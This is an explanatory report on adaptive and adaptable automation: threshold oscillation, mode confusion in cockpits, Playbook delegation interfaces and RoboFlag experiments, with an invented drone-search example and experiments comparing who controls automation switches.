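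A low off-threshold can keep the aid on after the operator has stopped needing it. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 35, and the sightings then slow down until workload would settle at 50 without the aid and 36 with it. An operator at 50 could easily plan the routes. But with the aid on, workload stays at 36, just above the off-threshold, so the software keeps planning the routes for as long as these conditions last. The operator may end up with too little to do, which adaptive automation was supposed to prevent.

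The other way to prevent oscillation is to trigger the aid by the demand of the task rather than by the workload that remains after the aid helps. If the software counts incoming sightings, the aid does not lower the count by taking over the routes, so it stays on from the start of the rush to the end. Such a trigger still does not measure how well the operator is coping. The aid can also switch on and off repeatedly if the count stays close to the threshold, so it is still useful to set the threshold for switching on slightly higher than the one for switching off.

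O'Hara and Higgins note that triggers can oscillate around a threshold, especially when they use physiological signals, which can rise and fall quickly. They suggest borrowing from the treatment of control-room alarms that "chatter", sounding repeatedly because a measurement such as a water level keeps drifting across the alarm's setting. The suggestion is sensible for noisy signals, but switching on an aid changes the workload, whereas sounding an alarm doesn't change the water level. A gap between the on and off thresholds that is wide enough to quiet a chattering alarm may therefore only slow down the switching of an adaptive aid that keeps cancelling its own trigger.

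A minimum dwell time, which makes the system stay in each state for a set period, has the same weakness. With the single threshold of 60 and a dwell time of five minutes, the aid comes on at 70 and brings workload down to about 41 before it can go off. One minute later workload is back above 60, but the aid can't come on again for another four minutes, and by then workload is nearly 79. The operator is interrupted less often but spends most of the unaided period overloaded. A designer could set a long minimum only for the time the aid stays on and let it come back on without delay, but control of the routes would still keep switching between the operator and the software.

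In 2013, Taylor and colleagues proposed a short delay before any switch, so that the system can check that a new level of demand will last. According to O'Hara and Higgins, they reasoned that changing the level of automation temporarily lowers performance, so it isn't worth switching for a brief fluctuation. O'Hara and Higgins's review found several researchers who expected rapid switching to be disruptive, but no research indicating how long a configuration should stay in force. The case against oscillation is therefore strong in control theory, but the right dwell time is a guess.

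### Losing track of the mode

Automation has modes when it can respond differently to the same command, or behave differently without one, depending on its current state. Mode confusion occurs when the operator acts on a wrong belief about that state. If the drone software has handed back the routes and the operator believes it is still planning them, the drones may reach their last waypoints and circle there while nobody plans the next leg.

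Nadine Sarter and David Woods did the best-known research on this problem by studying airline pilots. In 1992 they published pilots' accounts of being surprised by the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, the computer that navigates and can guide the aircraft along a programmed route. In an experiment published in 1994, they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip with tasks and events chosen to probe their knowledge of the system. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not fully understanding how the modes worked. These difficulties were greatest in unusual situations when the pilots had little time.

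Their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, explains why such errors had become harder to avoid. In simpler devices, the mode changed only when the user changed it, so users could keep track by remembering what they had done. Cockpit automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a safety limit, or when a pilot enters something for another purpose. A pilot who remembers every button press may still be wrong about the mode. The resulting error is often a failure to act, since the pilot sees no reason to intervene.

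On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because the autopilot was set to a higher altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft became too slow and too low and struck the seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

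The Board also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It said a contributing factor was the complexity of the autopilot and autothrottle, which the manufacturer's documents and the airline's training had not explained well enough.

Silva and Hansman (2015), whose analysis O'Hara and Higgins adopt, distinguish three ways in which a pilot's belief about the mode can differ from the actual mode. The automation may change mode without the pilot realising it, as on Flight 214. The pilot may expect a change and believe it has happened when it hasn't. Or the automation may change to one mode while the pilot believes it has changed to another. They recommend conspicuous displays for unnoticed changes, training and cross-checks for changes that never happened, and a combination of these for changes where the pilot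 is wrong about the new mode.

All of this comes from conventional autoflight, which changes mode according to the aircraft's state and the crew's inputs, not measurements of the pilot's workload. O'Hara and Higgins infer that adaptive systems risk the same errors, because an operator can miss a change of configuration and keep working to the old division of tasks. The inference is reasonable, but the risk could be larger or smaller than in conventional autoflight. It could be larger because a trigger based on the operator's physiology gives fewer clues than an aircraft levelling off at a chosen altitude. But the drone software has only two states to track, far fewer than an airliner's autoflight system, which could make the risk smaller.

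The number of states matters because the number of possible changes grows faster. A system with two states has two possible changes, from manual to automatic and back, while a system with five has twenty if it can go from any state to any other. O'Hara and Higgins conclude from experience with flight management systems that a system can have too many configurations, but they found no figure for the limit in the research.

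Using several levels of automation may help people learn how a system works, even if sudden changes between levels confuse them. In a 2003 study by Ryser, which the same review describes, trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant mostly by hand, mostly with high automation, or with different levels in different trials. The trainees who used different levels developed the best understanding of what the automation did. But the level didn't change during a trial, so they never had to notice a switch while busy with something else.

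### Making the mode and the trigger visible

The obvious response to both surprise and mode confusion is to show operators what the automation is doing and why it switched. Woods described much existing automation as "strong" and "silent", meaning that it could act quite independently but gave little feedback. Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when and why control moves between the pilot and the automation.

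A signal on the display only helps if the operator looks at it and understands it. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the automation's mode indications. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and sometimes saw a mode indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

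Christopher Miller and Harry Funk designed a more ambitious display for the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, one that showed the inferences behind the system's help. They had found that helicopter crews spent about a third of their time communicating about the work itself, such as stating intentions and confirming who would do what. The display therefore showed what the system had inferred about the current mission context and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the system. Crew members could correct any inference that was wrong.

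Eight pilots flew realistic simulator missions with and without the display. O'Hara and Higgins report that the pilots judged the display useful and rated their workload lower with it, but didn't rate their own performance as better. The evaluation is encouraging because it used professional pilots, which few studies in this literature do. It provides little evidence about whether the display prevents mode confusion, because its results were the pilots' own ratings.

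A similar display for the drone operator might show that the software is controlling the routes because four drones reported sightings in the past minute. This would be more useful than a moving workload meter with a mark at 75. The operator could see a switch coming on the meter, but only by continuing to watch it during the rush that made the switch likely.

### Switches at the busiest moment

A system designed to help when workload is high tends to change the operator's job when the operator is busiest. Before benefiting from the software's route planning, the operator has to notice the takeover, drop a half-finished plan and work out which parts of the hillside the software's route will cover.

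The clearest experimental support that O'Hara and Higgins report for any of these concerns comes from a 2011 study by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues. Students supervised a simulated ground robot on reconnaissance and had to spot threats and changes on a map. High levels of automation helped under both low and high task load, but the switching involved in adaptive automation harmed performance when task load was high. The researchers attributed this to the switching distracting participants who were already very busy.

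An earlier, related experiment by Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) was more favorable to adaptive automation. When the load rose, threat detection declined less with adaptive automation than with static automation, but it declined just as little under manual control. When the load fell, threat detection was better with adaptive automation than with either alternative. O'Hara and Higgins call the results of the two experiments mixed.

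Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) tested the effect of switching itself, using Tetris. The automation showed players where the falling block would land, and on some trials it came on or went off partway through. A shift in either direction disrupted players' mental rotation. In the hardest version of the game, players did better when the help came on than when it went off, while the opposite was true in the easiest version. The shifts followed a fixed schedule, so a good trigger might have switched at better moments. But the loss of help alone is unlikely to explain the disruption, since gaining help was disruptive too.

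These results suggest a simple condition for an adaptive aid to be worthwhile, which is that it should save more effort between switches than the switches cost. Suppose each switch takes 15 seconds of the drone operator's attention, and the software saves the operator 20 seconds of work for every minute it has the routes. If it switches every minute, as with the single threshold above, then in two minutes the operator saves 20 seconds and spends 30. If it switches every three minutes, then in six minutes the operator saves 60 seconds and spends 30. The same aid is a burden in one design and a help in the other. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

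The drawbacks of automatic switching may also depend on whether the aid suits the task. In another experiment with a simulated ground robot, Taylor and colleagues found that adaptive help worked better than static automation when it matched the task's kind of mental demand. Mismatched help was much less effective and sometimes raised workload. They attributed this to the help being distracting without providing enough benefit to compensate.

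O'Hara and Higgins expect workload under adaptive automation to be lower than under manual control but probably higher than under static automation, because of the extra interaction. Several of the studies they describe don't fit the comparison with static automation. In a drone simulation by Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011), for example, participants rated their workload lower when a performance trigger changed the automation than when the automation was static. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found the same advantage with help that came on only under high task load. In these simulations, the benefit of well-timed help seems to have outweighed the burden of tracking the automation.

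Handing work back can be harder than taking it over. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a control system for normal operations with manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels, which its operators choose between. If the system detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor or a turbine trip, it reverts to manual. There may be good reason for this, since automation designed for normal operations could do the wrong thing in an abnormal plant. But the operators then get the work back just as they have to find out what has gone wrong. (Safety systems are separate, and this control system can't alter them.)

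The usual remedy is advance notice. Vogl and colleagues recommend ample warning before automation withdraws, so that the pilot can prepare. They base this advice on earlier theory and research, not on a test of different warning times. Notice is also easier to give for some switches than for others. Software that predicts a rush from the arrival of sightings can give ten seconds' notice before taking over the routes. Software that waits until the operator makes errors is already late to help, and a notice period would delay it further. A sudden failure may allow no notice.

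Notices also interrupt the operator. O'Hara and Higgins report that Maere and colleagues (2010) found that prompts from automation raised workload and harmed performance if they came too fast, while too few prompts left operators without information they needed. Letting operators control the rate helped. In an oscillating system, advance notice would make matters worse, because the operator would have to deal with a warning as well as a switch every minute.

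### Who was supposed to be doing it?

Frequent switching also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a task. If a drone misses a gully during a handover, the operator may have thought the software was still planning its route when it had already returned control. The record will show who was in charge of the routes at that moment, but not whether the operator had a fair chance to know.

The problem is worse when two people share the work. Prinzel quotes Wiener's observations from automated cockpits in the 1980s, where one pilot often couldn't easily see what the other was entering into the flight computer. Airlines relied on a strict division of duties between the pilot flying and the pilot not flying, but Wiener saw that division becoming less clear. Some airlines required the captain or the pilot flying to approve each entry before it took effect, but crews seldom did this. Prinzel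 warns that adaptive automation could lead to more accidents involving poor cross-checks unless crews can clearly see what it is doing. This warning, like the case for mode confusion, is inferred from conventional cockpits.

Steinhauser and colleagues (2009) recommend that the system control the changes but let humans intervene when it misses something. They add that operators should retain control, "or perceived control", to keep them satisfied and motivated. Perceived control might do that, but it would not address Billings and Woods's concern, because an operator who only appears to control the switches is still responsible for what happens after them.

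The evidence on these problems is also limited because most of the experiments that O'Hara and Higgins review used students with little training and simplified desktop simulations. Professionals might cope better with switches because they know the job and the system well. But they might also cope worse, because a real control room has far more to keep track of and several people may be relying on the same belief about what the automation is doing. At the time of the review, the adaptive systems that nuclear plant designers were developing switched only when operators told them to.

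## How do delegation interfaces and playbooks let the operator set the level?

A button that hands route planning to the software gives the drone operator only two settings. But during a search, the operator may want the software to plan most of the routes, keep every drone away from a power line and leave one drone under manual control. A delegation interface lets the operator give instructions like these in as much detail as time allows. The best-known example is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain can direct the whole team by naming a play that every player has learned.

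### Effort, surprise and competence

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, base their case for delegation on a trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is how reliably the person and the machine together do the right thing across the situations they meet. Workload includes the effort of operating the automation. Unpredictability is the operator's inability to know exactly what the automation will do and when. With a given technology, a designer who wants more competence must accept more workload, more unpredictability or both.

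Suppose one drone photographs a fresh footprint by the stream, and moving two others there would help the search. The operator can redirect them by hand, which takes effort. The software can redirect them instead, but then they may leave the ridge when the operator was counting on them to stay. If nobody redirects them, the operator has an easy and predictable job but is less likely to find the hiker.

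Adaptive automation keeps workload down but is less predictable. The operator doesn't have to plan the routes or decide when to hand them over, and so is less sure at any moment who is planning and what will happen next. Manual control is more predictable but takes more work, and a static design fixes the balance between workload and predictability before the flight. With adaptable automation, the operator can choose that balance and change it during the mission. For example, the operator might leave open ground to the software and concentrate on the gully where the hiker is most likely to be.

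Delegating also takes effort, so the operator still faces a trade-off between effort and surprise. The argument for delegation is that the operator is usually the best judge of where effort is worthwhile. This trade-off is a way of comparing designs rather than a measured law, since nobody has a common unit for effort and surprise.

Miller and Parasuraman use delegation between people as their model for letting operators set the level of automation well. A search leader might tell an experienced volunteer to "do the eastern slope" but give a new one a map with the route drawn on it. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller says the supervisor must stay responsible for the result and keep enough authority to match, which avoids the authority–responsibility double bind. The subordinate must know the work, the supervisor must know the subordinate's limits, and they must share a language for tasks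 and goals.

Each instruction also sets the range of decisions the subordinate may make. If the subordinate could decide nothing, the supervisor would save no work. Some unpredictability therefore remains under delegation, but within limits the operator has set. An operator who has told the software to search the eastern slope may not know which drone will fly where, but does know that none of them should fly over the western slope.

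### Five ways to give an instruction

Miller distinguishes five kinds of delegation by what the supervisor provides, and the subordinate has a different duty in each. The examples here involve the drones.

| What the operator provides | Example | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Get the whole eastern slope photographed by dusk." | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
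| A plan | "Fly parallel lines from the ridge down to the stream." | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| A constraint | "Stay away from the power line." | Avoid the thing named, or report that it can't |
| A stipulation | "Pass over the shepherd's hut on the way." | Include the thing named, or report that it can't |
| A policy | "Woods near water matter more than open ground." | Do as well as possible by those priorities |

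Goals and plans lead to different behavior when conditions change. If fog covers the slope, drones given a plan should keep flying their lines and taking photographs, even if the pictures show only fog. Drones given a goal should look for another way to get usable pictures, and the software should tell the operator if it can't find one. A goal gives the software more freedom to help but makes its behavior harder for the operator to predict. The operator can limit that freedom with constraints and stipulations, without writing out every step.

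A policy is useful when the operator can't foresee particular decisions but knows what matters. Miller describes a system that let military commanders set priorities for a crowded communications network. A commander might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if they came from a reconnaissance task and named a certain satellite and destination. When a request arrived, the software worked down the commander's list and used the first rule that matched.

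The order of the rules therefore matters. Suppose the drones share a slow radio link, and the operator writes one rule that gives pictures a value of 0.3 and another that gives pictures of a possible person 0.9. A picture of a possible person matches both rules. If the specific rule comes first, the picture gets 0.9 and goes to the front of the queue. If the general rule comes first, it gets 0.3 and may sit behind routine battery reports.

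Miller's system also handled several layers of command. A senior commander could use their own value as a ceiling or floor for a junior commander's, or have the software combine the two. For example, if the rescue coordinator sets a ceiling of 0.5 on all drone pictures while a helicopter is using the link, the operator's value of 0.9 drops to 0.5.

No system at the time supported all five kinds. Miller's Playbook prototypes handled plans and stipulations, while the network system handled policies. He expected Playbook to need only modest changes to handle goals and constraints, and acknowledged that his team had not yet run rigorous tests with people.

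### How the software fills in the rest

A short instruction works only if the software already contains a lot of knowledge about the task. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, describe how they built this knowledge into an interface for uncrewed combat aircraft.

The core of the design is a task model that the operator and the software share. It divides each task into smaller ones, with rules about their order and which are optional. In one example, a ground attack must include an approach, an attack and a return. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, in which case the planner must choose among three known methods. The approach must begin with a takeoff, but assembling in formation afterwards is optional.

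Before anyone plans a mission, each task in the model is a template with blanks. The operator turns it into an instruction by choosing among the possible subtasks and filling in details such as a location. A play is a short name for one of these templates, usually in the middle of the task hierarchy. When the operator calls a play, they authorise any version of the subtasks below it that fits the template.

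The operator rarely needs to give commands at the lowest level of the hierarchy. The most detailed command a person wants to give may be to move to a position, leaving the software to determine the flap settings. A commander could in principle specify a flap setting of 3.17 degrees for a particular hundredth of a second, but the plan would be out of date before takeoff.

The second component, an automated planner, breaks the operator's tasks into subtasks until it reaches actions the aircraft's control software can carry out. It also tracks how each choice limits the others, a technique called constraint propagation. For example, if a distant target would use most of an aircraft's fuel, the planner can rule out a long detour on the way home.

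The planner uses this reasoning to complete partial plans and to check whether they are feasible. It can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. When the operator hands over an unfinished plan, the planner either completes it while keeping everything the operator specified or reports why it can't. A separate component then makes small adjustments during the flight.

In the prototype, an operator planning a mission to disable an airfield had to specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The automated planner could do the rest, so a workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections. An operator with more time could open any part of the plan and choose the formation, the aircraft or the route.

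### One search, from call to flight

The same machinery could run the search for the hiker. In this example, the play's name is "Search area", and its template has the drones launch, fly to the area, cover the ground, report sightings and return. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. **The operator calls the play** and outlines the eastern slope on the map, an area of 360 hectares. After allowing for travel and a battery reserve, each drone can search for 24 minutes and cover 3 hectares a minute. Six drones can cover 6 × 24 × 3 = 432 hectares, so the request is feasible.
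2. **The operator constrains the route** by marking a power line for the drones to avoid. The detour costs each drone 2 minutes of searching. They can still cover 6 × 22 × 3 = 396 hectares.
3. **The operator takes one drone by hand** and sends drone four to hover over a gully just outside the slope. The other five can cover only 5 × 22 × 3 = 330 hectares, so the planner reports that the plan is 30 hectares short. The operator decides to watch the gully for 10 minutes and then release the drone. That leaves it 12 minutes to search 36 hectares, which brings the total to 366.
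4. **The operator lets the planner complete the rest.** It divides the slope among the drones, gives drone four a smaller share, and chooses the altitudes and the order of the search lines.

The operator has made four decisions and the planner perhaps several hundred. The report in step 3 is the most useful part of the exchange, because without it the operator could easily have assumed that five drones were enough and learned otherwise when the batteries ran low.

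The plan has only 6 hectares to spare, so if a headwind takes more than 2 minutes in total from the drones' search time, they can no longer cover the slope. Miller would have the planner keep checking the plan during the mission and report when it is no longer likely to work. The software also has to account for what has already happened. If the drones are already circling nearby when the operator calls the play, it should skip the launch. Miller listed this as one of the unsolved problems in moving Playbook from planning before a mission to control during one.

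Calling a play can also establish what the software will report to the operator. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that delegating should shape what the automation communicates, since nobody can follow everything it does and still save effort.

### Why no single level describes the search

Once the operator has adjusted a play in this way, it is hard to say what the level of automation is. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposes describing it along three dimensions. (Despite the title, Playbook is adaptable in this report's terms, because the operator makes the changes.)

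Miller counts an increase in abstraction, authority or aggregation as more automation. Abstraction is how broad a task the software takes on. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" works at a more abstract level than one who needs to be told the airline, the hotel and the car. Authority is how far the software may go without checking with the operator. Aggregation is how many resources it controls, such as one drone or six.

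In Miller's scheme, the operator chooses one of seven settings for the software's authority over a task. With full authority, the software decides and acts without reporting. With "inform", it reports what it did. With "override", the operator can step in, and with "approval", the software has to wait for consent. With "recommend", it proposes a course of action, but the operator decides what to do and who will do it. With "monitor", it only comments on the operator's own plan, and with "none", the operator has not delegated the task.

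An operator can choose a different setting for each part of a play. In Miller's example, a drone has to fly over a target and photograph it. The software might need approval to launch the drone, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the photograph. The table below shows possible settings for the hiker search, and its last column gives the nearest step on the ten-level scale.

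| Part of the search | Authority | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering over the gully | None | The operator flies drone four | 1 |
| Choosing a sighting for a closer look | Recommend | The software suggests one, and the operator decides | 4 |
| Changing the search lines | Inform | The software changes them and then tells the operator | 7 |
| Holding the other drones steady in the wind | Full | The software does it without reporting | 10 |

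The average is 5.5, which falls between asking for consent and allowing a veto on the ten-level scale, but no part of this search works either way. The average would be the same if the operator took over the search lines and gave the software the gully at level 7, although that would be a very different job.

The operator can also set the software's authority over resources separately from its authority to choose a plan. For example, the software might be free to use the team's six drones but need approval to borrow one from the neighbouring team. It would then have to ask before carrying out a plan that needs a borrowed drone, even if it was free to choose that plan.

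Standing rules can also limit the operator's choices. Miller's example is a military rule that a human must always approve the release of weapons, which would give the software at most "approval" authority for any task that included weapons release. By contrast, some flight control commands happen in a way that no person could inspect, so the software must have full or "inform" authority over them. Miller's scheme also leaves open whether a person can use an override in time, and in an emergency their authority may mean little if they can't.

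In experiments on levels of automation, a result for "high automation" may therefore depend on whether the software had a broader task, more freedom or more vehicles. A single number for the level of automation can still be useful for one well-defined function, such as choosing a route, but not for a whole mission that an operator has divided up.

### Testing the idea with RoboFlag

The main early tests used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised a team of robots against an opposing team of the same size. Participants could send a robot to a chosen point on the field (waypoint control) or call plays such as patrolling the border. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that used a simple form of Playbook with teams of up to eight robots.

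In the first experiment, participants with the delegation interface won more often and took less time when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The second experiment compared plays alone, waypoints alone and both together. Participants did best when they could use both, though they reported slightly higher workload. This fits Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off, since participants gained competence by accepting some extra effort.

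The third experiment, described by Furukawa in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, compared eight interfaces that offered different amounts of choice. Some allowed only waypoints, some allowed plays, and some allowed "superplays" that gave a whole group of robots a strategy, such as defence. The interfaces also differed in whether a command went to one robot, to all of them, or to as many as the participant selected. The most flexible interface let participants choose both the kind of command and the number of robots.

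Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Furukawa describes the benefit with eight robots as "eliminated" in one place and "somewhat reduced" in another. This is awkward for delegation, because the main reason to want it is to let one person supervise more machines.

Participants reported higher workload with eight robots than with four, and with only waypoints than with plays, so plays seem to have reduced workload. The likely problem with full flexibility was the number of decisions it required. A participant had to choose among a waypoint, a play and a superplay, decide how many robots to assign to it, and repeat both decisions when the opponent moved.

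Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator, running 1,000 simulated trials of 60 seconds of play for each combination of interface and team size. Furukawa assumed that operators would take longer to decide when they had more options, and that they would have to step in more often with waypoints than with plays and more often with eight robots than with four. For example, when operators could select the number of robots, Furukawa set the chance of having to step in at 0.2 for waypoints with four robots and 0.4 with eight, and at half those values for plays.

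The model predicted high workload for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, and its predictions broadly followed the participants' ratings. But it underestimated workload when every command went to all the robots, and it matched better only after Furukawa changed the chance that the operator would have to step in. The extra decision time was also an assumption. The simulation therefore shows only that the burden of choosing could explain the result.

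Squire and Parasuraman (2010), in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, again used the same kind of game, with four or eight robots, and measured how long participants took to give the next command. Participants were faster when they repeated a task than when they switched tasks, and switching took longer at a high level of automation than at a low one, possibly because participants who had left more to the robots needed longer to find out what the robots were doing before redirecting them.

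Participants lost about as much time in each switch with eight robots as with four. Slower switching is therefore a less likely reason that flexible interfaces lost their advantage with eight robots, although participants may have needed to switch more often. The result also suggests that delegating to a large team can still be workable, and that designers can help by reducing the number of times the operator has to switch tasks.

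The RoboFlag experiments tested whether more flexible control is better than less flexible control. The second and third experiments varied the options participants had but included no condition in which the system switched by itself, so they do not show that adaptable automation beats adaptive automation. They also had no planner like the one in Miller's design to complete a half-finished plan, and much of the saving in effort should come from that step.

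### Delegating when there is no time

Rouse argued that the system should have authority because people who need help are too busy to arrange it. This argument counts more against delegation than against a simple on-off button, because an operator who delegates may have to choose a play, specify an area and check the result. Miller acknowledges the problem in *Delegation Architectures*, observing that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

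His answer is that operators can adjust the effort as well as the level of automation. As Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, puts the point, calling a play is very fast, giving more detailed instructions takes longer, and negotiating or reviewing a plan takes longer still but may produce a better one. Suppose the software saves the drone operator 20 seconds of work in every minute. A 10-second call pays for itself in half a minute, while 90 seconds of detailed instructions take four and a half minutes to do so. An operator in a rush should make the short call. (The numbers are invented.)

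A short call is less precise than detailed instructions. Miller and colleagues give the example of a pilot who tells an uncrewed aircraft to reconnoitre an area. The command takes only a moment, but the aircraft may then take any path at any speed. They compare this to calling a play on a basketball court, rather than discussing it during a time-out or inventing it in the locker room. The operator can work out the details beforehand and use the short name under pressure.

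With a policy, the operator can do even more of the work at a quiet time. Operators of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for example, could set conditions before a mission. Such a rule can be wrong in the same ways as any critical-event trigger, but the operator chose it, knows what it is and can cancel it when the mission changes.

These replies work best when the operator can anticipate the rush or still has a few seconds to spare. They don't help an operator who is incapacitated or hasn't noticed that they are overloaded. The RoboFlag result with eight robots also suggests that a very simple delegation interface may be better than a flexible one for a large team of robots. A designer could keep the detailed options but hide them during the busiest parts of a mission, so that the operator sees a few plays and a way back to manual control.

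### Writing the plays in advance

Before an operator can use the task model, someone has to write it, working out which subtasks each play contains, which are optional, what order they come in and which details a person must supply. In the 2002 prototype, operators could choose among three types of mission. The designers intended to let operators define new types but had not yet built the feature.

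A play is a template, so it can cover many situations. "Search area" works for any slope the operator can outline, with any number of drones and any places to avoid. Operators can also combine smaller plays or change one step, so designers do not have to write a separate play for each case. Goals and policies cover some of the remaining cases, since they describe what the operator wants and leave the method open. Miller would keep policies in any complete system for this reason, even though more specific instructions usually get closer to the result the supervisor wants.

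Writing plays also takes less work in professions that already use written procedures. Pilots have checklists, and military units have standard missions that everyone knows by name. In a 2021 paper, Gülnaz Tokadlı, Michael Dorneich and Michael Matessa evaluated a playbook for an airliner with a single pilot, in which an automated teammate would take on some of the missing second pilot's work. Pilots already divide their duties according to written procedures, so a cockpit playbook can start from those. A single-pilot cockpit is also a hard test for a playbook, because a lone pilot in an emergency has nobody else to work out what the automation is doing.

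The US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners applied the idea on a larger scale in IMPACT, an interface that let one operator supervise a dozen simulated air, ground and surface vehicles defending a military base. The operator called a play, such as inspecting a particular place, by mouse, touch or speech, and the software proposed a vehicle and a route. The operator could then accept the proposal, choose another vehicle or change the planning criteria, for example to prioritise a quick arrival.

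Plays suit base defence because many of its tasks recur, such as patrolling a fence or checking a gate. But IMPACT combined plays with a planner, recommendations and new displays, so good overall performance would not show how much the plays contributed. IMPACT also returns some of the initiative to the software. An operator who accepts nearly every vehicle it recommends still has authority over the choice, but may exercise very little judgement.

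Two of IMPACT's designers, Mark Draper and Gloria Calhoun, had earlier worked with Miller on an interface that offered levels of control closer to manual. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that a delegation interface should aim for all the flexibility of a human supervisor. In practice, operators need a way to intervene when no suitable play exists.

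### When the operator calls a play that doesn't fit

A manual option helps only if the operator sees the need for it. A familiar play is quick to call and usually works, so an operator may use it out of habit in a situation it doesn't suit. Someone who has used "Search area" all morning might call it again after learning that the hiker is moving, when the drones should get ahead of the hiker instead of covering the whole slope. Operators who mostly call plays may also get slower at flying by hand.

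An experiment could test whether plays make people complacent by giving some participants powerful plays and others only simple ones, then staging an event that none of the plays suits, so that everyone has to fly by hand. If plays do cause complacency, the participants with powerful plays should react more slowly.

Participants who called plays could also react fastest, if doing so had left them more attention for the event. But that result would be only partly reassuring if the experiment was short, because they would have learned the manual controls very recently.

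An operator who has relied almost entirely on the same plays for a year may be slower to recognise a situation they don't cover and less able to fly through it. A partial misfit may also be harder to notice than a complete one, because a play that works fairly well but misses the most likely hiding place gives the operator little reason to reconsider.

The feasibility check catches only some of these errors. A planner can report that five drones can't cover 360 hectares, but it can also produce a feasible plan for searching the wrong slope. To catch more errors, the planner needs information about what operators normally want, beyond what the instruction says. Miller calls this shared background of rules and priorities a "backplane". In American football, for instance, a team captain doesn't have to tell the players not to bring guns onto the field.

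Some existing systems contain a little of this background. Drones may return to a set point if they lose their control signal, and may issue an alert when their fuel falls to the minimum needed to get home. Miller proposes connecting such safeguards to the plays, so that the software would warn a pilot before starting a play that would use too much fuel. The drone software could similarly ask for confirmation if the operator sent all six drones away from the hiker's last known position.

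Miller calls this no "panacea", because the operator's explicit instructions can interact with the software's background rules in unexpected ways. Each new rule may prevent a bad plan, but it also gives the operator more to learn about the system. If the software holds back a drone to preserve its battery and the operator doesn't know the rule, the refusal will be as surprising as an automatic change in the level of automation.

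## Which performs better when the two are compared directly?

Neither adaptive nor adaptable automation consistently led to better task performance in the few experiments that compared them, and most differences were small. Operators who controlled the switching often reported a higher workload, but in several experiments they were also more active, more confident or better informed about what the automation had done.

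A 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun found that publications on adaptive automation outnumber those on adaptable automation by about ten to one, according to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025). The few direct comparisons are also hard to combine, because "adaptable" has meant anything from a key that turns on ten seconds of help to a prompt that a pilot can accept or ignore.

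### Ten seconds of help at a time

One of the first direct comparisons used the EEG loop that switches a tracking task between a participant and the software. After testing that loop, Bailey and colleagues had another 36 students do the same simulated flight tasks. Half could press the space bar to hand the tracking to the software for 10 seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the other 18 was yoked to one of these students.

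Participants with the key rated their workload at 73 on a 100-point scale, against 61 for their yoked partners, and they managed the fuel tanks significantly worse. Both groups had the same breaks, so the extra workload probably came from controlling them. Participants with the key had to judge whether their tracking was slipping and decide whether to take a break. Their yoked partners couldn't foresee the switches, but in this task that seems to have been less of a burden than choosing when to switch.

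Bailey and colleagues then compared the participants who had the key with those whose own EEG did the switching. The EEG group rated their workload about 20% lower, at 59. This is the only significant difference between the two systems in the researchers' manuscript for NASA. The EEG group made slightly smaller errors in tracking and fuel management, and the group with the key caught slightly more failures of the automated gauges, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

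The two systems were also tested in separate experiments, and only the EEG participants wore electrodes. The yoked groups provide a rough check on whether this mattered, because their participants had no control over the automation. They rated their workload at 63 in the EEG experiment and 61 in the other, so a general difference between the experiments is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the systems.

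The same check gives less support to a claim about situation awareness. After each trial, the screen went blank and participants had to report the readings of five gauges. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) report in the published abstract of *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that the adaptive system led to better awareness of the gauges and lower workload. In the manuscript, participants averaged 68% correct with the adaptive system and 64% with the adaptable one, a difference treated as marginal. The two yoked groups differed by 10 points in the opposite direction. The published analysis presumably differed from the manuscript's, but a 4-point gap is weak evidence when the yoked groups differed by that much.

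There is somewhat better evidence that the EEG loop helped participants whose answers to a questionnaire about how readily they trust everyday automation suggested complacency. In this group, people whose own EEG controlled the switching knew the gauges about as well as everyone else, while people on a partner's schedule did worse.

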